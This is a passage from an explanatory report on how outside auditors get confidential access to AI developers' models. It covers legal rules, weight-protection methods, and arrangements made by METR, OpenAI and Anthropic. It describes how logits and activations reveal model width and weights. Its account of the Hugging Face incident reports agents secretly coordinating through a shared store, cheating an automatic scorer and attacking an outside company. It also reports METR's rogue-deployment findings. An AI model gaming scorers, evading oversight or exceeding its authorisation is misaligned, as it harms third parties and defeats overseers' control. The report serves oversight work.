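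California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, avoid much of this conflict by exempting trade secrets. Hattingh expects them to withstand legal challenges better than AB 2013, partly for that reason and partly because the public interest in preventing mass deaths is so clear. But such an exemption lets companies initially decide what to withhold, so someone independent should be able to check their decisions, as in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*.

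Hattingh sees an advantage in settling the rules early. The longer companies invest expecting certain information to stay secret, the stronger their claim that a later disclosure law takes their property.

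## How can auditors study a model without being able to copy it?

Legal remedies cannot undo a leak, so a company that admits auditors will mainly want to prevent one. The right precaution depends on what might leak and how. Restricting access to the weights does not stop an auditor from remembering a training method, and criminals can hack even an honest auditor.

### Copied weights and imitated answers

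The worst leak would be a copy of the weights, but the files are too large to smuggle out easily. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If the auditors' computer could send out at most 1 gigabyte a day, copying the model would take 2,000 days. Limiting outgoing data therefore protects the weights well, but it does little to protect a secret that fits in one sentence, such as which data filter worked best.

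A competitor can also imitate a model without having its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) note in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that complete lists of next-token probabilities are useful for this because they contain far more information than the answer alone. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that AI companies accused rivals of distillation campaigns in 2026.

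Any customer can collect a model's ordinary answers, so auditors add to the risk of copying mainly when they receive something customers do not, such as hidden chains of thought, full probabilities or an unreleased model. These are among the things auditors most often ask for.

### What logits give away

Logits can also reveal part of a model's architecture. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of d numbers, the hidden vector h, by a matrix of weights W. The result is a list z with one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

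z = Wh

Companies often keep a model's width, d, secret because it gives a clue to the model's total size. The width is usually far smaller than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that this difference lets an outsider work out d.

Take a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. The table gives its logits for three prompts:

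| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, h = (1, 2) | Prompt B, h = (3, 1) | Prompt C, h = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| bird | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An outsider sees only the logits, not W or h. But in every row, the logit for prompt C equals the logit for B minus the logit for A. A fourth prompt's column would also be a combination of columns A and B, because any hidden vector of two numbers is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a combination of the others. The rank here stays at 2 however many prompts the outsider tries, so the outsider can infer that the width is 2.

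The same holds for real models. If Q is the matrix of logits from n prompts and H is the matrix of their hidden vectors, then Q = WH, so the rank of Q cannot exceed d, and it almost always equals d once n is larger than d. Rounding errors slightly obscure the rank, so the researchers calculated Q's singular values, which measure how much the columns vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the method gave 2,047.

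Commercial services did not show customers all the logits, but some showed log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let customers raise the logits of tokens they chose. A customer could therefore push a few tokens at a time to the top of the list and use their log-probabilities to reconstruct the full set of logits. At 2024 prices, Carlini and colleagues spent under $20 to recover the whole final matrix, apart from an unknown linear transformation, of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage. They found the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its final matrix would cost under $2,000. They warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

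The final matrix is a small part of a model, and nobody could run the model with that alone. Finlayson and colleagues, who independently discovered much the same method, suggest that companies might choose not to fix the leak, because the set of logits a model can produce works as a signature that outsiders could use to check which model a service is running.

A company could also give auditors only part of the list. If an interface always returned scores for the same 100 tokens and no others, the rank could not exceed 100 and the width would stay hidden. Auditors could still measure how likely a model is to begin a dangerous answer with "Sure". This approach would not work for an auditor who needs all of a layer's activations, because counting them gives that layer's width.

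### Auditors who work for several companies

Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator testing models for several developers might unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. An evaluator who has seen how one company solved a problem is unlikely to forget the solution when advising the next.

METR (2026) describes how it tries to prevent leaks. It gives every unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows whose model it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see what it writes. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. In its policy, METR also warns about less obvious leaks, such as the name of a calendar event on a meeting-room display, or a statement that METR does not have access to some model, which helps a listener guess which models it does have.

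These rules protect names, dates and transcripts better than they protect general know-how. However, companies already accept the risk that their own staff will take such tacit knowledge to a competitor. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to do this, because AI developers regularly recruit from each other.

### METR's two security incidents

An auditor that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for hackers. METR (2026) reported two incidents from that year and believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either.

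The first incident began in March, when a researcher ran AI agents on a personal rented server. The researcher had no access to sensitive material, but the server held a key to METR's account for using public models. An app on the server, written largely by AI, had a flaw that silently switched off its login check and left it open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the app and got the key by asking one of the agents for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model access, which the developer had given METR for free. The key had no spending limit, and METR was slow to notice because its own tests use so much computing and produce so many odd errors.

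In May, hackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to advanced models, began a longer campaign. They tried stolen passwords, sent phishing messages to staff and used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. At the time, METR's public website for reading test transcripts had a bug that could have exposed unpublished data. Its database was supposed to contain only material from non-sensitive models, but someone had included some sensitive transcripts by mistake. The hackers probed the affected part of the site but apparently didn't find the bug. METR took the site down when it learned of the campaign, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent security researcher later reported.

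METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public websites from its internal systems and added spending alerts where it can. An outside security firm checked its findings on the first incident. But METR wrote the account itself, and several AI companies saw it before publication and asked for minor wording changes.

METR already had a security certification and strict rules about who could see what. Both incidents involved weaknesses outside those rules: a personal server and a misfiled transcript. A developer could reasonably conclude that keeping sensitive material on its own computers is safer, with auditors working there remotely or in person.

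### Interfaces that run the auditor's tests

A research interface lets an auditor send instructions to a model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The instructions might be to fine-tune the model on 100 examples, return the activations from one layer, or add a vector to those activations while the model is running. If the interface accepts any analysis, the auditor has de facto white-box access. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic project, offers researchers this kind of remote access to large open models. It shows that such interfaces are practical, but it doesn't test whether they can keep weights secret, because anyone can already download the weights of those models.

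Blocking downloads of the weights is not enough to keep them secret. Suppose an auditor can record the list of numbers x that enters one of the model's weight matrices and the list y that comes out, so that y = Wx. After as many independent examples as there are numbers in x, the auditor can arrange the inputs in a matrix X and the outputs in a matrix Y, then solve for the weights:

W = YX⁻¹

An auditor could reconstruct a matrix with 4,096 inputs from 4,096 suitable examples of its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues warn about this kind of reconstruction, but say that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to be a serious risk. A ban on sharing weights would therefore block some harmless requests and allow some dangerous ones. Casper and colleagues instead suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having someone adjudicate.

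They also describe a "flexible query" interface that makes requests easier to check:

1. The developer gives the auditor a mock model and mock data, which have the same format as the real ones but contain no secrets.
2. The auditor writes and debugs a test, with complete access to the mock versions.
3. The developer runs the finished test on the real model and data.
4. The auditor receives the results.

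The developer can inspect the auditor's code before running it and limit the output to, say, a table of scores. This would make it hard to hide a copy of the weights in the results. But audits often depend on following up unexpected results. An auditor who found an odd activation would have to write another test and wait for the developer to approve it, which would use up much of a short evaluation.

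Both kinds of interface protect the developer much better than they protect the auditor, because the developer can read the auditor's tests and the auditor has to trust that the results came from the real model.

### Rooms on the developer's premises

Auditors can work faster in a secure research environment at the developer's offices, where they can have full access to a model on the company's devices and question the staff who built it. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries that AI companies could copy, including escorts, background checks, accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file an auditor opens. Each auditor would also see only what their task required.

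Some auditing already happens on-site. METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

A room without an internet connection protects a model's weights well, because nobody can memorise billions of numbers. It protects ideas much less well, because an auditor can leave remembering, for example, that a certain training method failed. Only a confidentiality agreement and the auditor's honesty then protect that secret.

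The auditors also give up some privacy, because the company owns the computers and can record which files they open and in what order. That record may reveal what they suspect. The company could also show them a different model from the one its customers use. Travel and supervision are expensive, so this arrangement suits a few long investigations better than routine tests of every new model.

### Secure enclaves

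A secure enclave is a part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the operating system and the machine's owner or operator cannot read it. Intel, AMD and Arm have designed processors with this feature. For an audit, the developer could put its model into the enclave and the auditor could put in its test questions. A program that both had approved would then run the test and release only the results.

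Both sides need to know that the enclave is genuine and contains the approved program. They check this through remote attestation, which Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes. For an audit it would work as follows:

1. The auditor sends the enclave a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
2. The processor calculates a hash of the program and settings in the enclave. Changing even one character of the program would change the hash.
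3. The processor signs the hash and the nonce with a secret key built into the chip.
4. The auditor checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the hash matches the approved program and that the nonce is the one just sent. The nonce prevents a dishonest company from replaying an old report.
5. If all three checks succeed, the auditor encrypts the test questions so that only the enclave can read them, and sends them.

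The developer can make the same checks before it sends the weights. Bicakci proposes a signed record for each evaluation that links the output to hashes of the input and the model, so someone could later confirm that nobody had altered the result.

Attestation proves which program ran and on what, but not that the test was good. It also identifies a model only by its hash, so to show that customers are using the model the auditors tested, the company would have to run its public service in an attested enclave too, or offer some other proof.

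Both sides also have to trust the manufacturer and read the approved program carefully, because a program that returns the model's full answers can leak whatever those answers reveal. Someone with physical access to the machine may also be able to attack the hardware. Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the guarantee for its H100 chip, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. This is a weakness if the enclave is supposed to hide the auditor's questions from the developer and the machine is in the developer's building. It would be better to put the machine in a data centre that neither side controls.

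Enclaves are probably closer to routine use than the other methods that can protect both sides. Microsoft already sells a service that runs language models in them and lets customers check the attestation. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has worked on enclaves for AI evaluation. Charnock and colleagues, who cite that work, say it is inconvenient that everyone involved has to be online at the same time. They think enclaves and other privacy-preserving tools must handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before auditors can rely on them at scale.

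Two other methods would not, in principle, require trusting the chip. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, and multi-party computation splits a calculation so that no participant sees all of it. Bicakci considers homomorphic encryption several orders of magnitude too slow for large language models, and multi-party computation has similar problems.

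### Zero-knowledge proofs about answers

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. For AI models, the statement might be "the model with this fingerprint produced this answer". An honest developer must always be able to produce a proof, a dishonest developer must have practically no chance of passing off a false one, and whoever checks the proof must learn nothing about the weights from it.

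In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, a prototype the company built with academic collaborators. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then attach a proof to any answer, showing that those weights produced it. An auditor would record the commitment of the model it tested, and anyone could later check whether the public service was using the same model.

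Anthropic tried FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per model; enough for roughly 16 million requests |
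| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip |
| Size of one proof | About 19 megabytes for a 1,024-token request |
| Checking one proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads |
| Extra computing | About 72 times that of running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

Constantin reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs about nine seconds, over 5,000 times faster, although the hardware may not have been the same. Older judgements about what is practical have therefore quickly become outdated. As recently as April 2026, Bicakci described such proofs as computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights.

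Proving every answer would still be far too expensive for a commercial service, but an auditor could check a random sample. If a company secretly uses a cheaper model for a share q of its answers, the chance that k random checks catch at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 5% and k = 100, the chance is over 99%. At FlashProve's speed, 100 proofs for requests of about 1,000 tokens would take roughly 16 minutes to produce and 28 minutes to check. The company would have to give its answers before learning which ones it had to prove. Otherwise, it could use the genuine model only for those.

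FlashProve has several limitations. *Sable*, a paper on a similar system, notes that FlashProve was tested on a 4-bit copy of the weights, which is less precise than the original. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which proposes improvements, adds that the architecture's basic dimensions must be public and that the model must choose its words by a fixed rule or from a fixed random seed. Developers who treat their architecture as a trade secret might object to publishing its dimensions.

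Anthropic's team also wrote computer-checked proofs that the protocol is secure, but according to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that the paper, the checked version and the working code match. Nobody has formally verified the program that produces the protocol's proofs. A mistake in it might leak information about the weights, but should not let a false proof pass if the program that checks them is correct.

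A proof of this kind can still reveal private information. *Sable* (2026) describes a system whose main proof reveals a little about the calculation each time. About 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a company's closed weights, so for now the system suits only models whose weights are already public.

Even a perfect proof shows only which model gave an answer, and that answer may still be false or dangerous. The developer also still sees the question, because it has to run the model to answer it.

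### Zero-knowledge proofs about training

Developers could also use zero-knowledge proofs to answer questions about training data without showing it to anyone. Charnock and colleagues cite one such method, ZkAudit (2024), as a possible way to provide secure access to datasets. In outline, the developer publishes commitments to its dataset and its weights, with a proof that training on the dataset produced the weights. An auditor then asks a question that a computer can answer exactly, such as whether a certain photograph is in the dataset. The developer calculates the answer in private and publishes it with a second proof.

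This would solve one of the publishers' concerns in their case against OpenAI, since they would not have to trust the company's account of its own search. But the ZkAudit paper demonstrates the method on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are tiny compared with a leading language model. Proving a whole training run is much harder than proving one answer, because training repeats a similar calculation an enormous number of times.

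The auditor must also specify exactly what to check. A proof can establish that no file in the dataset matches a given list of hashes, but it can establish that the dataset contains nothing harmful only if someone first writes a program that defines "harmful". A system limited to exact checks leaves little room for the human judgement used with LAION-5B, where Thiel used the first matches to search for similar images and a child-protection centre then checked them where it could.

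### Hiding the questions from the developer

An auditor who runs a private test through a developer's interface reveals the questions to the developer. The developer could then train the next model on them or, as Casper and colleagues warn, adjust the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat, for example if it saves the conversations and later uses them for training.

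The usual protection is a promise not to keep the data. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, points out that customers have no evidence that a provider's software keeps this promise. In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several companies that run models for others, in some cases on requests marked for "zero data retention". OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many such companies, then removed 125 of their endpoints from its zero-retention list. These cases show that such promises sometimes fail, though they do not show that any AI developer has copied an auditor's test.

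An auditor can check whether its test questions have leaked by holding some of them back. Suppose it writes 1,000 questions of similar difficulty, divides them at random into two sets of 500 and uses only one set for a year. If next year's model answers 85% of the old questions correctly but only 70% of the unused ones, the difference is almost six times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The old questions have probably reached the training data. This check detects a leak only after it has happened, and the held-back questions can't serve as unused ones again.

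The developer and the auditor would each prefer to run the audit on their own computers, because otherwise the developer has to hand over its weights or the auditor has to hand over its questions. An enclave keeps both the weights and the questions hidden, so it fits this problem better than a zero-knowledge proof from the developer, which protects only the weights.

If the auditor keeps its test questions fully private, the developer can't check whether they were fair or fix the faults they revealed. The auditor could release a few of the questions the model failed afterwards and replace them in the next test.

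### Comparing the safeguards

A company can combine these methods, for example by using an enclave for confidential test questions and a room for documents and interviews. The table uses Charnock and colleagues' access levels, AL1 to AL3. Its ratings are inferences from the evidence above.

| Safeguard | Access it can support | Maturity in late 2026 | What someone must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
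| Remote interface | Model access up to AL3, depending on which requests it accepts | Working for open models; companies offer narrower versions, such as fine-tuning services | The developer to run the real model and not keep the tests; the auditor not to reconstruct weights |
| Interface with a mock model | Model access up to AL3 and questions about data, but with slow follow-up | Proposed | The developer to run the approved test on the real model and report the true result |
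| Secure room | AL3, including documents and interviews | In use | The auditor's discretion; the developer to show the real model and records |
| Secure enclave | Any model access that the approved program allows | Commercial for running models; early for audits | The chip's manufacturer, the approved program and whoever has physical access to the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof of answers | AL1 queries, with proof of which model answered | Working prototype; too costly for every answer | The proof software; the developer not to keep the questions |
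| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Exact questions about training data | Demonstrated on small models | The proof software; the auditor to have asked the right questions |

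## What access do AI companies give outside evaluators?

Technical safeguards make it less risky for a company to give outside evaluators access, but they don't oblige it to do so. As of December 2026, outside evaluators study the leading American models mainly under voluntary agreements. The terms differ widely, even among evaluators of the same company's models.

### From pre-release tests to work inside the company

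Apollo Research says that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before its release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, that some evaluators also had earlier checkpoints of its o3 model. Pre-release testing continues alongside newer arrangements. METR published summaries of its pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and of Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

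Outside evaluators need more than a pre-release test to judge whether a company's reasoning about risk is sound. In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR some unredacted internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. METR has since reviewed several more of Anthropic's risk reports.

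Evaluators then began to test the companies' defences from the inside. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Later, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. METR says both exercises found new weaknesses. A test of a finished model would probably have missed them, because they were in the monitoring systems.

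### The Frontier Risk Report

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month in early 2026. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The answer depends on a company's security as well as its models, so METR asked for information about both. METR describes the procedure:

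1. Along with its internal models and their raw chains of thought, each company gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on it but had no right to approve it.

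METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. The companies probably would not have chosen to publicize this conclusion, which suggests that METR had real editorial freedom.

METR discloses a serious weakness in the procedure. A company could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its information. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave. Four companies finished, but readers can't tell whether any others started, so the results are a better guide to these four companies than to the industry. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

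### Investigating the breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a large test of its agents' hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to cheat the automatic scorer. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the scorer worked.

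OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the three could see and do during six days at OpenAI's offices. They agreed on seven questions with the company:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
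- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned remedies. The researchers could therefore explain what the agents had done, but not why OpenAI had failed to stop them. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* for that explanation. OpenAI says it hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

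The agreement also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune (2026) incorrectly reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts they reviewed did date from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

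The researchers could not query the main model involved, an unreleased prototype. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the most informative experiments, which would have changed the agents' circumstances to see whether they would do something worse. The researchers had only records of what the agents had already done.

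Those records improved during the investigation. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that over-represents agents that joined the attack. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The researchers picked 100 messages at random and checked whether the new set included the agents that wrote them. They concluded that it covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. They had planned to stay only two days, so without the return visits they would have had to publish conclusions based on the first sample.

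Nine OpenAI researchers also answered their questions in some depth. Time was a bigger constraint. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The three researchers had to delegate most of the analysis to AI agents, which wrote over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. OpenAI had to raise its usage limits tenfold for even this analysis to be possible.

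Goyal and colleagues point out that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which defines a critical safety incident narrowly. OpenAI could have refused to let in any outside investigators, so METR had little leverage over the terms.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That pledge is much easier to keep than the chief executives' promises, because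 a company can partner with an evaluator while giving it little access.

Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team can, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

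OpenAI divided the work among four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire (an interpretability company) and Transluce (a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models). The table compares OpenAI's terms with Anthropic's. A dash means no detail is confirmed.

| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | What they cannot see | Duration | Who pays | Who approves staff | How disputes go up |
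|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR (six people) | Internal tools and systems, almost as freely as Anthropic's risk assessment team | — | Ongoing, from October 2026 | METR's policy is to take no payment | — | — |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research (six people) | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and what they flagged | Material outside the agreed scope | Four months | — | — | OpenAI's dispute procedure |
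| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Other training runs, in the first phase | — | METR's policy is to take no payment | — | OpenAI's dispute procedure |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; raw chains of thought; selected alignment tests; many transcripts; safety documents | Anything further that OpenAI declines to share | Six weeks, from early December 2026 | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | OpenAI | To OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and the Safety and Security Committee |
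| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | — | — | — | — | OpenAI's dispute procedure |

Apollo Research will examine the four claims about scheming that it says a developer should be able to make. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in one very large training run, and can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

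Transluce will check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of how an evaluator can object to a company's decisions. The last stage of the process is the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee, which is outside OpenAI's management but still part of OpenAI's structure. Transluce plans to publish what extra access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

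Goodfire's work may be very useful, but it is closer to consulting than to the audits the other three do. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

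Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. The embedded arrangements in the table are all at Anthropic or OpenAI. Google and Meta gave METR internal models for its pilot in early 2026, but xAI did not take part.

Even very good access may not produce a clear answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it meant.

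### OpenAI's terms and Altman's promise

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

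Apollo Research can speak freely only with OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could discourage employees from reporting problems that managers would prefer to hide. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and can request official statements about things they learn informally.

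Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, says the company is sharing the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing its key safety claims. This answer is reasonable if the evaluators already know what they are looking for. To check whether training rewarded deception, for example, they need the training records much more than years of office messages. But evaluators may also need to discover problems that nobody thought to put in the agreement. Von Arx supports interviewing employees for this reason, saying that they "help you find your blind spots".

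Few dispute that OpenAI's terms are weaker than Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In September, Apollo Research argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, but two months later it accepted a narrower arrangement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents this arrangement as a step towards embedded evaluation and stresses that Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce also calls its pilot a first step. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

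Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. He thinks it plausibly meets the White House Accord, but worries that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger promise. That worry is fair, though the 2027 assessment will be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than a first pilot.

### How independent are the evaluators?

An evaluator that depends on a company's money may hesitate to criticise it. Anthropic pays Accenture directly to embed evaluators who will attack its newest models, test its safeguards and assess the models' alignment. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Accenture is a huge firm and could survive losing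 the contract, but its evaluation team might not. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better but does not yet exist.

METR avoids this problem by relying on donations. In August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. It accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for the Hugging Face investigation, but that is less than 1% of the commitments, so METR could probably have paid for it. Its dependence on companies for access matters more, because donations can't buy unreleased models or raw chains of thought that a company refuses to share.

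METR says this affects its work. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR says it let companies leave the pilot silently partly because it needs strong working relationships with them. It also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. During the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers also worried that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. METR stands by its conclusions in both cases.

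Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

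METR's record is some evidence that these ties do not make it useless as a check. It has found weaknesses in the monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and has published conclusions that were uncomfortable for several companies. But readers cannot see which criticisms it left out, so they cannot tell how much the ties have affected its judgement. Gyges is more convincing about authority, because a company that dislikes a report can give the evaluator less access next time without formally ending the relationship.

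Rules can reduce some of these conflicts. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments cover conflict disclosure and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period typically makes people wait before moving between an assessor and the company it assesses. This gives evaluators less reason to please a future employer, but it doesn't address existing friendships.

Another approach is to set minimum conditions for all evaluations, as the AI Evaluator Forum has done in its published standard, AEF-1. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, which should help readers compare that evaluation with others. But the documented conditions may not meet the standard, and because the standard is voluntary, companies can refuse evaluators who insist on it. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist specifically for embedded evaluations.

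Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. If a second team can repeat a test and get the same result, the public has less need to trust the first team's independence. Repeating a test is difficult when only one team has seen the evidence.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Both work alongside the staff they assess and see confidential records, but bank supervisors have much greater legal powers. In the United States, federal law lets examiners of national banks investigate all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Regulators can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its executives. METR can do none of these things, and Anthropic can end METR's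 access, whereas a bank cannot remove its examiners.

National banks also pay fees to fund the regulator that examines them, so taking money from the companies they examine does not by itself make examiners powerless. Unlike an AI company that pays a private evaluator, a bank cannot withhold the fee because it dislikes a finding. A compulsory fund for AI evaluations could give private evaluators the same protection. Federal law also bars senior examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave the regulator.

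Legal powers do not guarantee good supervision. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision and found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Statutory powers would therefore answer Gyges's objection about authority, but not necessarily the objections about staffing and social ties.

METR, an embedded evaluator, can publish its conclusions about Anthropic, whereas bank examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential. According to NPR, METR's November report on how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research prompted calls for new regulation. METR cannot order Anthropic to change anything, so its influence depends heavily on what it can tell the public.

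## Who decides what auditors may publish?

An evaluator can learn a great deal inside a company but be unable to publish much of it. Readers can check the report's conclusions against the evidence it includes, but the more evidence the company removes, the more they have to trust the evaluator's interpretation.

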